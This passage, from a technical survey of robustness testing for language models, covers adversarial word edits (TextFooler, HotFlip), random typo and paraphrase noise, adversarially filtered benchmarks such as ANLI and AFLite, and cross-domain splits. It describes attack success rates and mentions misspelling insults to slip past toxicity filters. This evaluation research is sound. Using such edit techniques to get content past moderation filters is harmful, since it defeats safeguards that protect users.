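These rates cannot be assumed to hold for the edits that the annotators never saw. The transfer filter may have raised the share of changed labels, since an edit that changes the correct answer is likely to change the predictions of all three models. The limit on editing probably lowered it. Some of the disagreement also has nothing to do with the attacks. On unedited MultiNLI pairs, the trained annotators matched the recorded label only 80% of the time. If five such annotators made their mistakes independently, about a quarter of unedited pairs would fail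 the last two filters.

The finished benchmark still contains doubtful items. In one pair of questions, an attack changed "influenced" to "infected" in a question about people who have influenced your life. The other question still asks who has had the greatest influence on your life. The answer key marks the two as equivalent, so a model loses a point if it answers "not equivalent", even though that is a reasonable reading.

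Most surviving edits have much better support than this, and they were still difficult for models of the time. DeBERTa (Large), a 2020 model that averaged 92.7% on GLUE, scored between 63% and 75% on the word-level edits, depending on the attack. Wang and colleagues had chosen those edits because they fooled three earlier models, so these scores don't show how often DeBERTa would fail on valid edits in general.

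Cao and colleagues used a similar procedure for the first such benchmark in Tibetan, in a version of their paper from November 2025. They discarded any edit that changed more than about a tenth of the characters, then showed three annotators the original and edited texts together. They kept an edit only if all three scored it 4 or 5 out of 5 for how little it altered the text's appearance or meaning. This rule is strict, but it measures similarity, not whether the original label is still correct. Having annotators label the edited text without seeing the original, as AdvGLUE did, would test that more directly.

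### Counting only valid attacks

Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, built a label check into the success rate itself. They also assumed that a deployed system would have a detector to flag suspicious inputs. Let C be the set of texts that the model f labels correctly, x′ the edited version of x, y the correct label, and d the detector's verdict. The usual success rate requires only that f(x′) ≠ y(x). The stricter rate adds two conditions, and 1[…] equals 1 if all three hold and 0 otherwise:

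ASR_strict = (1/|C|) Σ_{x∈C} 1[f(x′) ≠ y(x) and y(x′) = y(x) and d(x′) = real]

A detector could bring this rate to zero by flagging everything, so Gupta and colleagues also report how often their detector flags ordinary text. It flagged 6.6% of ordinary MultiNLI examples and 0.8% of ordinary news items.

They ran five attacks on 19 models, using 100 examples from each of the two datasets, and had GPT-4 decide the correct label of each edited text. TextFooler's success rate against GPT2-XL, a model from 2019, fell on MultiNLI from 94.9% by the usual measure to 6% by the stricter one. The rate fell less for DeepWordBug, which edits characters: by 51.5 points on MultiNLI and 20.3 on the news items.

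More than 6% of TextFooler's edits probably kept their labels. Based on GPT-4's judgements, TextFooler and two other attacks changed the correct label of about 40% of the MultiNLI examples, averaged over the models. If that figure held for GPT2-XL, changed labels could bring the success rate down from 94.9% to no lower than about 55%, and the detector would have to account for the rest of the fall. Gupta and colleagues had trained the detector on TextFooler's own edits, an advantage that a defender would not have against an unfamiliar attack. It still caught 40% to 84% of the valid edits from most other attacks on MultiNLI, but it was less effective against BAE.

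The 40% figure is itself uncertain, because Gupta and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 mislabels 10% to 20% of the edited texts. A wrong label on an unchanged example looks like a changed label. Suppose that GPT-4 errs 20% of the time and spreads its errors evenly over the two wrong labels. If the true share of changed labels is c, GPT-4 will report

0.9c + 0.2(1 − c) = 0.2 + 0.7c

For a reported share of 0.4, c is about 0.29, or about 0.35 with a 10% error rate. The correction is rough, but it suggests that the true share is below 40% and still large.

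The error estimate comes from comparing GPT-4's labels with those of one of the paper's authors. The two agreed on 80% of TextFooler's MultiNLI edits, after excluding the 35% that the author found impossible to label. Those texts have neither kept their label nor gained a new one, so any label a judge gives them is arbitrary. The sample is also small. If 6 of 100 attacks succeed, a 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from roughly 2% to 13%.

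### Attackers who do not need natural text

One objection to this filtering is that an attacker may not care whether a text reads well. Morris and colleagues accept this for some settings and give the example of someone who alters an illegal PDF to get it past a filter. The people who download it know that someone has changed it but don't mind, as long as they can still use the content. Similarly, someone can badly misspell an insult to get it past a toxicity filter, provided the target still understands it.

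Tests of such a filter can therefore reasonably drop the grammar and non-suspicion constraints, but they still need the label check, because the filter is right to let an insult through if the edit has made it harmless or unreadable. A low success rate is also less reassuring here, because an attacker who can rewrite a message and try again needs only one version to get through. Even a 6% success rate per message could be enough.

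## What do random typos and paraphrases measure?

Most people who mistype a question do so by accident, not to fool a model. A tester can measure how well a model handles these errors by writing a noise model, a fixed rule for making random edits, such as "replace a letter with a neighbouring key in one word out of twenty". The tester applies the rule to the whole test set without looking at the model's answers, then scores the model. The edits must still leave the correct labels unchanged, but the tester isn't running a search that would favour edits that change them.

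Let ℓ be the loss, here 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and let q(x′ | x) be the probability that the noise model turns text x into x′. The tester estimates the average loss of the model f:

L_avg = E_(x,y) E_(x′∼q(·|x)) [ℓ(f(x′), y)]

E stands for an average, taken over the noisy versions of each text and then over the texts. An attacker instead looks for the worst version in a set S(x) of permitted edits:

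L_max = E_(x,y) max_(x′∈S(x)) ℓ(f(x′), y)

Suppose there are 20 possible edits, each with an independent 2% chance of causing an error. A single random edit causes an error 2% of the time, but a search over all 20 has a 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%, chance of finding at least one that does. With 200 such edits, the chance would be about 98%, even though the model is no worse.

A model's failures on different edits of the same text are not independent. If each of 20 edits causes errors on 2% of texts, the average error is 2%, but a search for the worst edit to each text could succeed on anywhere from 2% to 40% of texts. It succeeds on 2% when the same texts fail under every edit, and on 40% when each edit breaks a different set of texts. A tester who wants both the average and the worst-case error therefore has to measure both.

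### Guided and random edits at the same positions

In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much the search adds. They picked random positions in 300 Wikipedia passages and edited each passage in two ways. The guided version used HotFlip's gradient estimate to shortlist 50 replacement tokens (words or pieces of words) for each position, tried them all, and kept the one that raised the model's loss most. The control put a random token at every position the guided version had changed.

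The loss is the average negative log-likelihood, which is higher when the model finds a text less predictable. For the smallest GPT-2 model, it was 3.92 on clean text. With up to 5% of tokens changed, it rose to 4.81 for random edits and 5.38 for guided ones. At 30%, it was 8.52 for random edits and 11.03 for guided ones. At both rates, the increase from random edits was over 60% of the increase from guided edits. Guided edits raised the loss more than random ones in all six models tested, the largest of which has 1.5 billion parameters.

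The guided loss also depended on the size of the search. At the 30% rate, it was 11.65 with a shortlist of 100 tokens but 8.91 with a shortlist of one, barely above the random control.

This comparison isolates the effect of the choice of replacement. An attack that also chose the positions, as TextFooler does, could raise the loss further. Neither kind of edit has to preserve meaning, and the loss appears to include the edited tokens, so part of the rise comes from the model correctly assigning low probability to out-of-place words.

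### Brittlebench

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent test of random edits, applied 15 kinds of edit to existing benchmarks.

| Group | Edits |
|---|---|
| Word-level | Typos, deleted stop words, spaces around punctuation, random runs of spaces, merged words, split words |
| Padding | Quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at both ends of the prompt |
| Augmentation | An added persona, emotional phrase or explanatory paraphrase |
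| Paraphrase | New vocabulary, new syntax, or a free rewrite, all by the language model GPT-4o |

The main results cover eight models and six multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU, ARC, TruthfulQA, MathQA, LogiQA and GPQA. The prompts contained no worked examples. Each cell below shows how many percentage points accuracy fell under the most harmful edit in the group, averaged over the benchmarks.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrase |
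|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 74.0% | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.5% | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.5% | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.7% | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7% | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

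These figures lie between the two formulas because each is an average over questions but a maximum over three to six kinds of edit. Typos alone lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by 4.3 points; its 6.5-point loss comes from random runs of spaces. Step-by-step reasoning reduced its average loss across three word-level edits only slightly, from 2.8 points to 2.4.

The paper's headline figure, a drop of up to about 21%, seems to be the 21.6 points that Llama 3.1 8B lost, half of its accuracy, when quotation marks surrounded the prompt. With worked examples in the prompt, it scored 10.7% under this edit, well below what guessing among four or five options would give. The scoring program accepted only answers inside a specified tag, so the model may often have failed to use the tag rather than chosen a wrong option.

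Romanou and colleagues also report that a single kind of edit changed the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. Any change in the order counts, including a swap between two models with nearly equal scores. The average rank correlation, which shows how large the changes were, was 0.82 for typos and 0.63 for line breaks when the models had no worked examples. For comparison, swapping one pair of neighbours in a ranking of six gives a correlation of 0.94, and swapping first with second, third with fourth, and fifth with sixth gives 0.83. The two commercial models were not part of this comparison.

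The last headline result is that edits account for up to half of the variance in performance. Let Y be 1 if the model answers a given version of a question correctly and 0 if not. Its variance has two parts:

Var(Y) = variance between questions + average variance within a question

The brittleness score is the second part divided by the total. Suppose a benchmark has two questions, and the model answers every version of the first correctly but only half the versions of the second. The variance between questions is 0.0625 and the average variance within them is 0.125, so the score is two-thirds. Adding a third question that the model always gets wrong reduces the score to one-third, even though the model handles changes in wording no better than before.

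The share of variance was about half for most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. It was over half on MMLU and GPQA and lower on the other four benchmarks. This variance is in right and wrong answers on individual questions, so the figure does not mean that half of the gap between two models' scores is due to phrasing. Romanou and colleagues call the share an upper bound, because they ran each version once and could not separate the effect of an edit from the model's own randomness. They also note that harsher edits would raise it automatically.

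Word-level edits were far more harmful on HumanEval, a code-writing test, where they cut Qwen3-32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9%. The models copied split words from the prompt into their programs, and a program with a variable called "numbe r" won't run. A space can change the meaning of code, so calling this edit harmless is questionable.

### Why do paraphrases do so little harm?

GPT-5 was the only model in the table to lose more than 1.2 points when GPT-4o paraphrased the questions. Romanou and colleagues suggest that the models may be robust to rewording, or that the paraphrasing may have made the questions easier, either because it replaced unusual wording with standard wording or because models do better on text written by models.

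Some of the results favour the second explanation. Robustness alone would leave scores unchanged, but paraphrasing raised Llama 3.1 8B's score by 1.8 to 3.2 points and Llama 3.1 70B's by 1.9 to 2.4. In *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level* (2025), questions reworded by a language model had lower perplexity than the originals, meaning that they were more predictable to a model, while typos raised perplexity. But the study concluded that naturalness did not explain the falls in performance. The paraphraser therefore probably standardises text, but it is unclear how much this helps the model.

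Romanou and colleagues also cite earlier work by Sun and colleagues in which paraphrases of the instructions, written by people, consistently lowered scores. That result does not show whether paraphrases of the questions, written by people, would have the same effect. A better test would have people and a language model reword the same questions, then compare the scores.

GPT-5 fits neither explanation well, since it lost between 4.6 and 5.7 points on paraphrases that barely affected Claude Opus 4.5. These estimates are imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0.7 to 12.4 points for the worst kind of paraphrase.

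Paraphrases that are harmless on average can still include harmful ones, such as those that Dubrovsky and colleagues trained a paraphraser to find.

### Typing errors in twelve languages

Typos depend on the keyboard, and keyboards differ between languages. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, built a noise model called MulTypo that uses the keyboard layout of each of 12 languages. It works as follows:

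1. Multiply the number of words by the chosen typo rate to get the number of typos.
2. Pick a word with probability proportional to the square root of its length, so a 16-letter word is twice as likely as a 4-letter one. Skip numbers, including those written as words.
3. Pick a position in the word, favouring later letters.
4. Replace the letter with a neighbouring key, insert an extra letter, delete the letter, or swap two adjacent letters that different hands would type.

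People judged whether the typos in 15 sentences looked natural. For English, they accepted 10 sentences on average when MulTypo made the typos, compared with 4.8 when the edits ignored the keyboard. MulTypo did significantly better in every language except Arabic. People may have found the other third of its English sentences unnatural because some had a typo rate of 70%.

Zhao and colleagues then tested 18 open models with up to 13 billion parameters. At a 10% typo rate, the smallest instruction-tuned Gemma model lost 9.9% of its clean score and the largest lost 3.7%. The Qwen models showed no such trend with size, losing 5.7%, 8.2% and 5.7% from smallest to largest. The loss also depended on the task. Qwen's scores on natural language inference hardly changed at the 10% rate, but its accuracy on school mathematics fell from about 40% to 27% at the 70% rate.

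The Gemma models did slightly better on English with 10% typos than without, but lost 10.6% on Bengali and 11.9% on Russian. Qwen lost 5.6% on English and only 3.3% on French, which does not support Zhao and colleagues' conclusion that English is consistently the most robust language. The sets of tasks also differ between languages, which may account for part of the variation.

### Fitting the noise to real errors

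A model's average failure rate on random edits indicates how often it will fail for users only if the noise model produces errors like theirs. Suppose model A fails on 1% of texts with a neighbouring-key slip and 10% of texts with a split word, while model B fails on 4% of each. If 90% of users' errors are slips and the rest are split words, A fails 1.9% of the time and B 4%. If the tester's noise model reverses those proportions, A's measured failure rate rises to 9.1% while B's stays at 4%, so the tester would choose B even though A fails less often for users.

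Fitting a noise model means estimating such proportions from recorded errors. *KeySense* (2026) does this for people who type with all ten fingers resting on a touchscreen. For each letter, it fits a distribution to where fingertips landed relative to the key, and it counts how often resting fingers set off other keys at the same time. It then samples from both to turn 7,700 words into 146,331 noisy examples. *KeySense* used these as training data, but a tester could generate a test set the same way.

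To estimate the probability that a scanner reads character c as c′, a tester can line up the scanner's output with the true text of pages where it is known, then divide the number of such misreadings by the number of times c occurs. Errors that merge characters, such as reading "rn" as "m", need their own counts. It is easier to take ready-made errors from a software library. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) used the library nlpaug to add typos and simulated scanning errors to students' answers, and both made a language model's grading less accurate. The simulated scanning errors may be more or less severe than a particular scanner's, so that scanner's errors may affect accuracy by a different amount.

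Zhao and colleagues found that this choice can matter a lot. They tested one 4-billion-parameter Gemma model on mathematics problems in up to four languages, using typos from three sources, including corrections in Wikipedia's edit history.

| Source of the typos | 10% rate | 40% rate | 70% rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random edits that ignore the keyboard | 46.9% | 26.0% | 12.0% |
| Wikipedia edits | 53.3% | 36.2% | 16.4% |
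| MulTypo | 53.8% | 42.7% | 38.8% |

MulTypo had the mildest effect of the three in 12 of 15 comparisons across five tasks and three rates, although Zhao and colleagues describe its effect as generally between the other two. At the 70% rate, accuracy with MulTypo was more than twice as high as with the Wikipedia edits. The Wikipedia edits are also an imperfect standard, because some replace a word with one of a different meaning, and writing an encyclopedia is unlike typing to a chatbot. MulTypo also leaves out touchscreens and automatic correction, which affect much of what people send to models.

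### Why scores from different studies are hard to compare

Two studies can both report a "5% typo rate" and mean different things. Chan and colleagues change 5% of characters, which affects about 23% of five-letter words. Zhao and colleagues count typos per word, so a 5% rate affects at most one word in 20. Brittlebench's default gives each word a 50% chance of a typo, which is far more often than most people make them. Averages from these three studies would differ even for the same model on the same questions.

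*Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested 41 models on sorting users' requests by purpose. Qwen2-7B had the highest accuracy on clean text, 71.8%, but typos reduced its accuracy nearly nine times as much as they reduced Qwen2.5-7B's. Clean accuracy is therefore a poor guide to robustness. The factor of nine is less certain, because it comes from one random set of typos in 500 requests, where a single changed answer changes accuracy by 0.2 percentage points. A ratio of two losses is also unstable when the smaller one is close to zero.

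Tran (2026), in *perturber*, argues that small differences between reimplementations of the same edit make robustness scores hard to compare, and offers a shared library of 68 edits, each with a name, fixed parameters and a random seed. Edits that do not call a language model always produce the same text from the same settings, so two studies can run the same test. Older toolkits such as TextAttack, AugLy and nlpaug also supply ready-made edits.

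Studies that share code can still use different tests for whether an edit preserves meaning. Romanou and colleagues used a language-model judge to check whether the correct answer to a question had changed, and it found no change in 99.8% of 2,400 cases. Tran used a judge to check whether the two texts had the same meaning, and it accepted only 74% of word-level edits. Even so, it accepted a rewrite of "What is the capital of France" that begins "Why did the capital of France".

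Average accuracy can also hide the effects of these edits. When Tran replaced words with others that are easily confused with them, average accuracy barely changed for any model tested, but about 50 answers changed for each, some from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. A test report should therefore give the number of answers that changed in each direction as well as the net change.

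## What happens when a model's errors select the test examples?

Test builders can also use a model's answers to decide which examples enter a test set, in two main ways. In model-in-the-loop construction, people write new examples until a chosen model gets one wrong. In adversarial filtering, an algorithm discards the examples in an existing dataset that simple classifiers easily get right. Researchers call the chosen model the adversary, although in an automatic attack the model is the target. Both methods produce harder tests than random sampling. But, as with saved attack examples, a model's score depends partly on how closely its errors resemble the adversary's.

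### The effect of keeping one model's errors

Suppose models A and B each err on 20% of a pool of 1,000 questions, and their errors are independent. A gets 200 questions wrong, and B gets 20% of those 200 wrong, which is 40. If the test builder keeps only the 200 questions that A got wrong, A scores 0% and B scores 80%, though they are equally good. A worse model that errs on 30% of the pool, again independently, would score 70% and look far better than A. In general, the score of a model M on this test is

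1 − P(M errs | A errs)

Leaving A out of the comparison does not solve the problem. Suppose model D also errs on 20% of the pool, but it was trained on data much like A's and shares 150 of A's 200 errors. On the selected examples, D scores 25% and B scores 80%. In practice, models' errors are seldom independent, because some questions are hard for all of them, so the gaps are usually smaller than in this example.

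The same arithmetic applies to people. If people also err on 20% of the pool, independently of A's errors, they score 80% on the test and A scores 0%. The selection therefore causes part of the gap between people and models on such a test.

### One round of Adversarial NLI

Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, built a test set (ANLI) in three rounds, with paid crowdworkers as writers. An example from the second round went through these steps:

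1. The writer saw a passage and a target label. The passage explained that melee weapons are for hand-to-hand combat, unlike ranged weapons. The target label was contradiction, worded for the writer as "definitely incorrect".
2. The writer wrote a hypothesis to fit the label: "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat."
3. The model labelled the pair, and the writer saw the probability it gave each label. It chose entailment, so the writer had succeeded. If it had chosen contradiction, the writer would have tried again with the same passage and label, up to ten times (five in the first round).
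4. The writer gave a reason for the model's error.
5. Two other people labelled the pair. One chose contradiction and the other neutral, so a third broke the tie by choosing contradiction. The example now counted as a verified error.

Nie and colleagues allowed only verified model errors into the test set, but the training set also included examples that the model had labelled correctly. They then trained a stronger model on the enlarged data and used it as the target for the next round. They reserved some writers for the test set so that a model could not score higher by learning those writers' habits during training.

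The adversary was a BERT model in the first round and a group of RoBERTa models in the other two, where the system picked one at random for each turn. Verified errors fell from 18.3% of all examples in the first round to 8.1% in the second and 8.6% in the third. The third round added passages from news, fiction and other genres. The error rate on its Wikipedia passages alone was 6.9%.

The scores below are historical, as all the models date from 2018 or 2019. Guessing would give 33%.

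| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary in that round | 0.0% (BERT) | 19.3% (RoBERTa) | 20.4% (RoBERTa) |
| BERT, trained on all rounds | 57.4% | 48.3% | 43.5% |
| XLNet, trained on all rounds | 67.6% | 50.7% | 48.3% |
| RoBERTa, trained on all rounds | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% |
| Verifiers' agreement with the writer's label | 86.1% | 84.6% | 83.9% |

The last row is the closest thing to a human score, but it does not measure human accuracy on the finished test. The verifiers' answers helped decide which examples entered the test, so comparing this row with the models' scores would unfairly favour the verifiers.

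The RoBERTa adversaries in rounds 2 and 3 scored above zero because each example only had to fool the one model picked for that turn. Their scores were still well below chance. Nie and colleagues take this as a sign that the writers had found weaknesses RoBERTa models share rather than quirks of a single model.

The table also shows signs of the selection effect. RoBERTa beat XLNet, another 2019 language model, by 6.2 points on the examples written against BERT. On the two test sets written against RoBERTa, XLNet led by 1.8 and 3.9 points. The 1.8-point lead could easily be due to chance, since that test set has only 1,000 examples. But selection cannot explain all of the difficulty, because BERT also did worse on the later rounds, which were not written against it.

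Writing examples to fool a model did not remove all the clues in the wording either. On ANLI, a RoBERTa model that saw only the hypotheses scored 46.3% in round 2 and 42.8% in round 3, within three points of the model that also saw the passages. Nie and colleagues attribute this small gap to the difficulty of the test. However, hypothesis-only models trained only on SNLI and MultiNLI scored close to chance, so ANLI's own training data must contain clues that carry over to its test.

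### Dynabench

In *Dynabench*, Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) turned this procedure into a web platform with four initial tasks: NLI, reading comprehension, sentiment analysis and hate-speech detection. For each task they report a validated model error rate, which is the number of errors that people confirmed divided by the number of examples. This rate ranged from 33.2% for NLI to 43.9% for hate speech.

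The 33.2% figure for NLI is hard to reconcile with ANLI. ANLI's three rounds make up nearly all of the 170,294 NLI examples that Kiela and colleagues list, yet the verified error rate across those rounds was only 9.5%. The 33.2% may describe only the newest round.

This kind of error rate has an advantage over a score on the finished test because it also counts the examples that failed to fool the model, so that model's result is not zero by construction. The rate still depends on the writers' skill and the feedback they receive, and Kiela and colleagues warn that the four rates they report are not necessarily comparable.

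### AFLite: discarding what simple classifiers find easy

*WinoGrande* (2019) introduced AFLite, short for "lightweight adversarial filtering", and Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, studied it in detail. Its purpose is to remove dataset artefacts that nobody has identified in advance. For SNLI, it works as follows:

1. Train a model such as RoBERTa on a random 10% of the data, then set that 10% aside.
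2. Use the trained model to turn every remaining example into a vector. These vectors stay fixed from now on.
3. Split the remaining examples at random into two parts. Train a linear classifier on the vectors in one part and have it predict the labels in the other. Repeat this with many random splits.
4. Give each example a predictability score, the share of its predictions that were correct. Only classifiers that did not train on the example count.
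5. Remove the examples with the highest scores, up to a fixed number k, as long as each score is at least a threshold τ.
6. Return to step 3 with the examples that are left. Stop when fewer than k examples reach the threshold, or when the dataset has shrunk to a chosen minimum size.

If E(i) is the collection of predictions for example i, and yᵢ is its recorded label, the predictability score is

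p(i) = (number of predictions in E(i) equal to yᵢ) / (number of predictions in E(i))

For example, *Getting Sick After Seeing a Doctor?* (2023) trained classifiers on 20 random subsets of the data and removed an example if more than 80% of the classifiers that had not trained on it labelled it correctly. An example that 10 classifiers had not trained on would be removed if nine of them labelled it correctly, but kept if only seven did.

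A linear classifier can only add up weighted evidence from the vector, so AFLite assumes that an example probably contains an artefact if the classifier labels it correctly. Le Bras and colleagues tested this on artificial data with two classes that no straight line could separate. They added features that revealed the class of 75% of the points. AFLite removed many of those points, after which a linear classifier again did badly but a non-linear one could still do the task. A linear classifier could use all the artefacts in this test, so the test does not show how AFLite treats real examples that are simply easy.

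Le Bras and colleagues reduced SNLI's training set from 550,000 examples to 92,000 and also filtered the evaluation data. For comparison, they trained the same models on 92,000 randomly chosen examples.

| | Full dataset | Random 92,000 | Filtered with RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 92.6% | 88.3% | 62.6% |
| BERT | 91.3% | 87.6% | 57.0% |
| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | 72.0% | 70.4% | 48.5% |
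| People | 88.1% | 88.1% | 77.8% |

Having less training data explains only about 4 of the 30 points that RoBERTa lost. The fall in the hypothesis-only score suggests that AFLite removed many examples with clues in the hypothesis. RoBERTa still beat BERT, even though the filter used RoBERTa's vectors. AFLite removes examples that simple classifiers can predict from those vectors, so the examples it keeps can include some that the finished model gets right.

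After filtering, RoBERTa went from 4.5 points ahead of people to 15.2 behind, even though people's scores fell by 10 points. Some of that change was to be expected, because the filter selected against RoBERTa and not against people. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may remove examples that are easy for good reasons. Li and colleagues consider filtered datasets more practical for testing than for training, because training on them often lowers scores on ordinary data.

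### Eighteen adversaries compared

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, examined how much the choice of adversary matters. They changed AFLite to train its classifiers only on training examples, score the evaluation examples as well, and remove every evaluation example whose score reached the threshold. They ran it with 18 pretrained models as adversaries on four datasets: SNLI, MultiNLI and two multiple-choice tests of common sense. They also trained all 18 models on unfiltered data and tested them on each filtered set.

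Stronger adversaries generally produced harder sets. Most of the models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MultiNLI evaluation set. On the set filtered with the strongest adversary, a version of DeBERTa, no model scored above 45%.

The models' ranking also changed from one adversary to the next, most of all on SNLI and MultiNLI. Part of this is noise, because all the models scored between about 35% and 45% with the strongest adversaries, so a few answers either way could move a model several places. Phang and colleagues accept this as a possible explanation, but such a test set would still be a poor basis for a leaderboard.

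When models were tested on examples filtered with their own pretrained versions, nearly all of them fell in the ranking, often by several places, and none rose. Noise does not explain this. Random reshuffling would push strong models down, since they have little room to rise, but it should also move some weaker ones up.

SNLI and MultiNLI include five annotators' labels for each evaluation example, so Phang and colleagues could also check how much the annotators agreed. Annotators agreed less on the examples left after filtering than on the full set, and they agreed even less when the adversary was stronger. These examples may be difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled.

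Selecting the examples a model gets wrong is likely to keep mislabelled ones, for the same reason that invalid edits collect among an attack's successes. Suppose 50 of 1,000 two-choice questions have the wrong answer in the key. A model that gives the correct answer 90% of the time will disagree with the key on 95 of the correctly labelled questions and 45 of the mislabelled ones. If the test builder keeps only these apparent errors, 32% of the test is mislabelled. If the model is right 98% of the time, it will disagree with the key on 19 correctly labelled questions and 49 mislabelled ones, and 72% of the test is mislabelled. People can catch many of these mislabelled examples by checking the labels, as ANLI's verifiers did.

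Phang and colleagues also tested the models on ANLI and on AdversarialQA, a reading-comprehension set whose questions people wrote to fool three different models. Both sets were hard for all the models. RoBERTa scored markedly below chance on the two ANLI rounds in which it was the adversary, while most other models were near chance. This supports the filtering result, but Phang and colleagues draw no firm conclusion about human-written examples because only two of the 18 models had served as adversaries for these sets.

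### Do such tests represent the task?

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, argue that finding examples on which current models fail is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark. A test of reading comprehension should cover the full range of skills that reading requires. If the model used to select the examples (the adversary) already handles negation well, the test will contain few examples with negation, and a new model that handles negation badly will lose few points. This also gives researchers an incentive to build models that are different from the adversary rather than better. Bowman and Dahl suggest someone could exploit this by avoiding the adversary's training data, so that the new model makes different mistakes.

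ANLI shows how much the contents of such a test can depend on how it is built. Of the first-round examples that Nie and colleagues analysed, 38% involved numbers, often dates and ages. They suggest this is because Wikipedia articles tend to begin with dates. In the third round, which used more varied passages and a stronger adversary, the share was 10% according to their table and 17% according to their text. Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020), in *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, labelled all three development sets by type of inference, so researchers can report a score for each type. The labels show how common each type is in the test, but not how common it is elsewhere.

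Kiela and colleagues concede that adversarial collection can make a dataset unnatural, and that nobody can account for models that do not exist yet. They reply that models can saturate static benchmarks and still have serious faults. Models that scored above 90% on SNLI and MultiNLI could not exceed about 50% on ANLI's later rounds, where people had confirmed the labels. As remedies, they propose using several different models as adversaries, giving writers real sentences to edit, keeping the old rounds, and testing on ordinary data as well.

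There is good evidence that the faults these examples expose are real. When Nie and colleagues added ANLI to RoBERTa's training data, the model's accuracy on a separate test of numerical reasoning rose from 62.1% to 80.6%, and its MultiNLI score did not fall. If the writers had found only quirks of the model they were trying to fool, training on their examples should not have helped so much on other tests. In Dynabench's hate-speech task, the model trained on all the earlier rounds scored 94% on HateCheck, a separate set of diagnostic tests.

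A verified error proves that a model has a fault, so the examples are not mere curiosities. But it does not show how often the fault matters in ordinary text, or which of two models has fewer faults overall, so the objection that the examples are unrepresentative remains. To compare models, Bowman and Dahl would accept a competition in which people try to fool several systems, so that no single model's errors select the test examples, and the organisers record how hard each system is to fool.

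They also recognise that filtering is attractive because small improvements are hard to detect when accuracy is already high. Detecting an improvement from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many examples as detecting one from 80% to 81%. They would solve this with larger or harder test sets whose difficulty doesn't come from a particular model's failures, but large sets with reliable labels are expensive. They estimate that collecting 500,000 examples with ten labels each would cost over $1 million.

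### Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) describes a benchmark of 2,500 very difficult questions from dozens of academic subjects. Before anyone could submit a question, the organisers' system tried it on several state-of-the-art models and rejected it if they answered correctly. The questions that passed went to reviewers with graduate-level knowledge, and then to the organisers and expert reviewers for approval.

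All the leading models had low accuracy at launch, which the paper presents as evidence of a large gap between them and academic experts. The screening made low scores likely for the models used in it, whatever their general ability. Their scores could still be above zero, because a model can answer the same question differently on different runs.

Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering each of 500 questions correctly and a 10% chance on each of another 500, so its expected score on the whole pool is 50%. If the test set keeps only the questions the model gets wrong on one run, it will contain about 50 of the easier questions and 450 of the harder ones. On a second run, the model will get about 45 of each group right, or 18% of the 500 selected questions. Its expected score has fallen by 32 points with no change in its ability.

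The actual questions were also meant to be extremely hard, so selection does not account for all of the difficulty. The models' accuracy on all the proposed questions, including those the screening removed, would help to separate the two causes.

Later models did not take part in the screening, so their scores depend partly on how closely they resemble the models that did. In the example above, a new model for which the same questions are easy and hard would also score 18%, while one that is equally accurate on the whole pool but has unrelated strengths would score 50%. A rise in scores from the models used for screening to their successors can therefore overstate the improvement. Comparisons among later models are more reliable, though those that resemble the models used for screening may still be at a disadvantage.

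The gap between models and experts has a similar bias, because the procedure selected questions that the models got wrong and whose writers presumably knew the answer. Questions with a wrong answer in the key would also pass the screening easily, so the reviewers had to catch them. As scores rise, any errors the reviewers missed will make up a growing share of the questions that models still appear to get wrong.

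## How are cross-domain splits made?

A cross-domain split makes an OOD test from existing text by using training and test sets that differ in source, genre, population, place or time. The tester doesn't need to edit the text or search for a model's errors, but has to decide which attribute divides the data and whether the training set includes any text from the test domain. The tester also has to check that the labels mean the same thing in both sets.

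Cross-domain splits can divide texts by genre (such as fiction or government reports), website, product type, or the group of people who wrote the texts or appear in them. Some of the benchmarks that Yu and colleagues survey combine datasets from separate sources. This is easy, but the datasets usually differ in more than the intended attribute. Partitioning one dataset keeps the collection and labelling procedure the same on both sides.

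If the training set contains nothing from the test domain, researchers call this domain generalisation and usually report average accuracy. If the domain occurs in training but is rare or tied to one label, they call it subpopulation shift and pay most attention to the group with the lowest accuracy.

### Film critics and the public

SST and IMDb, two collections of film reviews, are one of the most widely used pairs in sentiment analysis. *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports that test texts average 19 words in SST and 229 in IMDb.

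| | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|
| Text | A single sentence | A whole review |
| Writers | Mostly professional critics | Members of the public |
| Who judged the sentiment | Paid readers | The reviewer, by giving a star rating |
| Original label | A score from 0 to 1 | Positive or negative |

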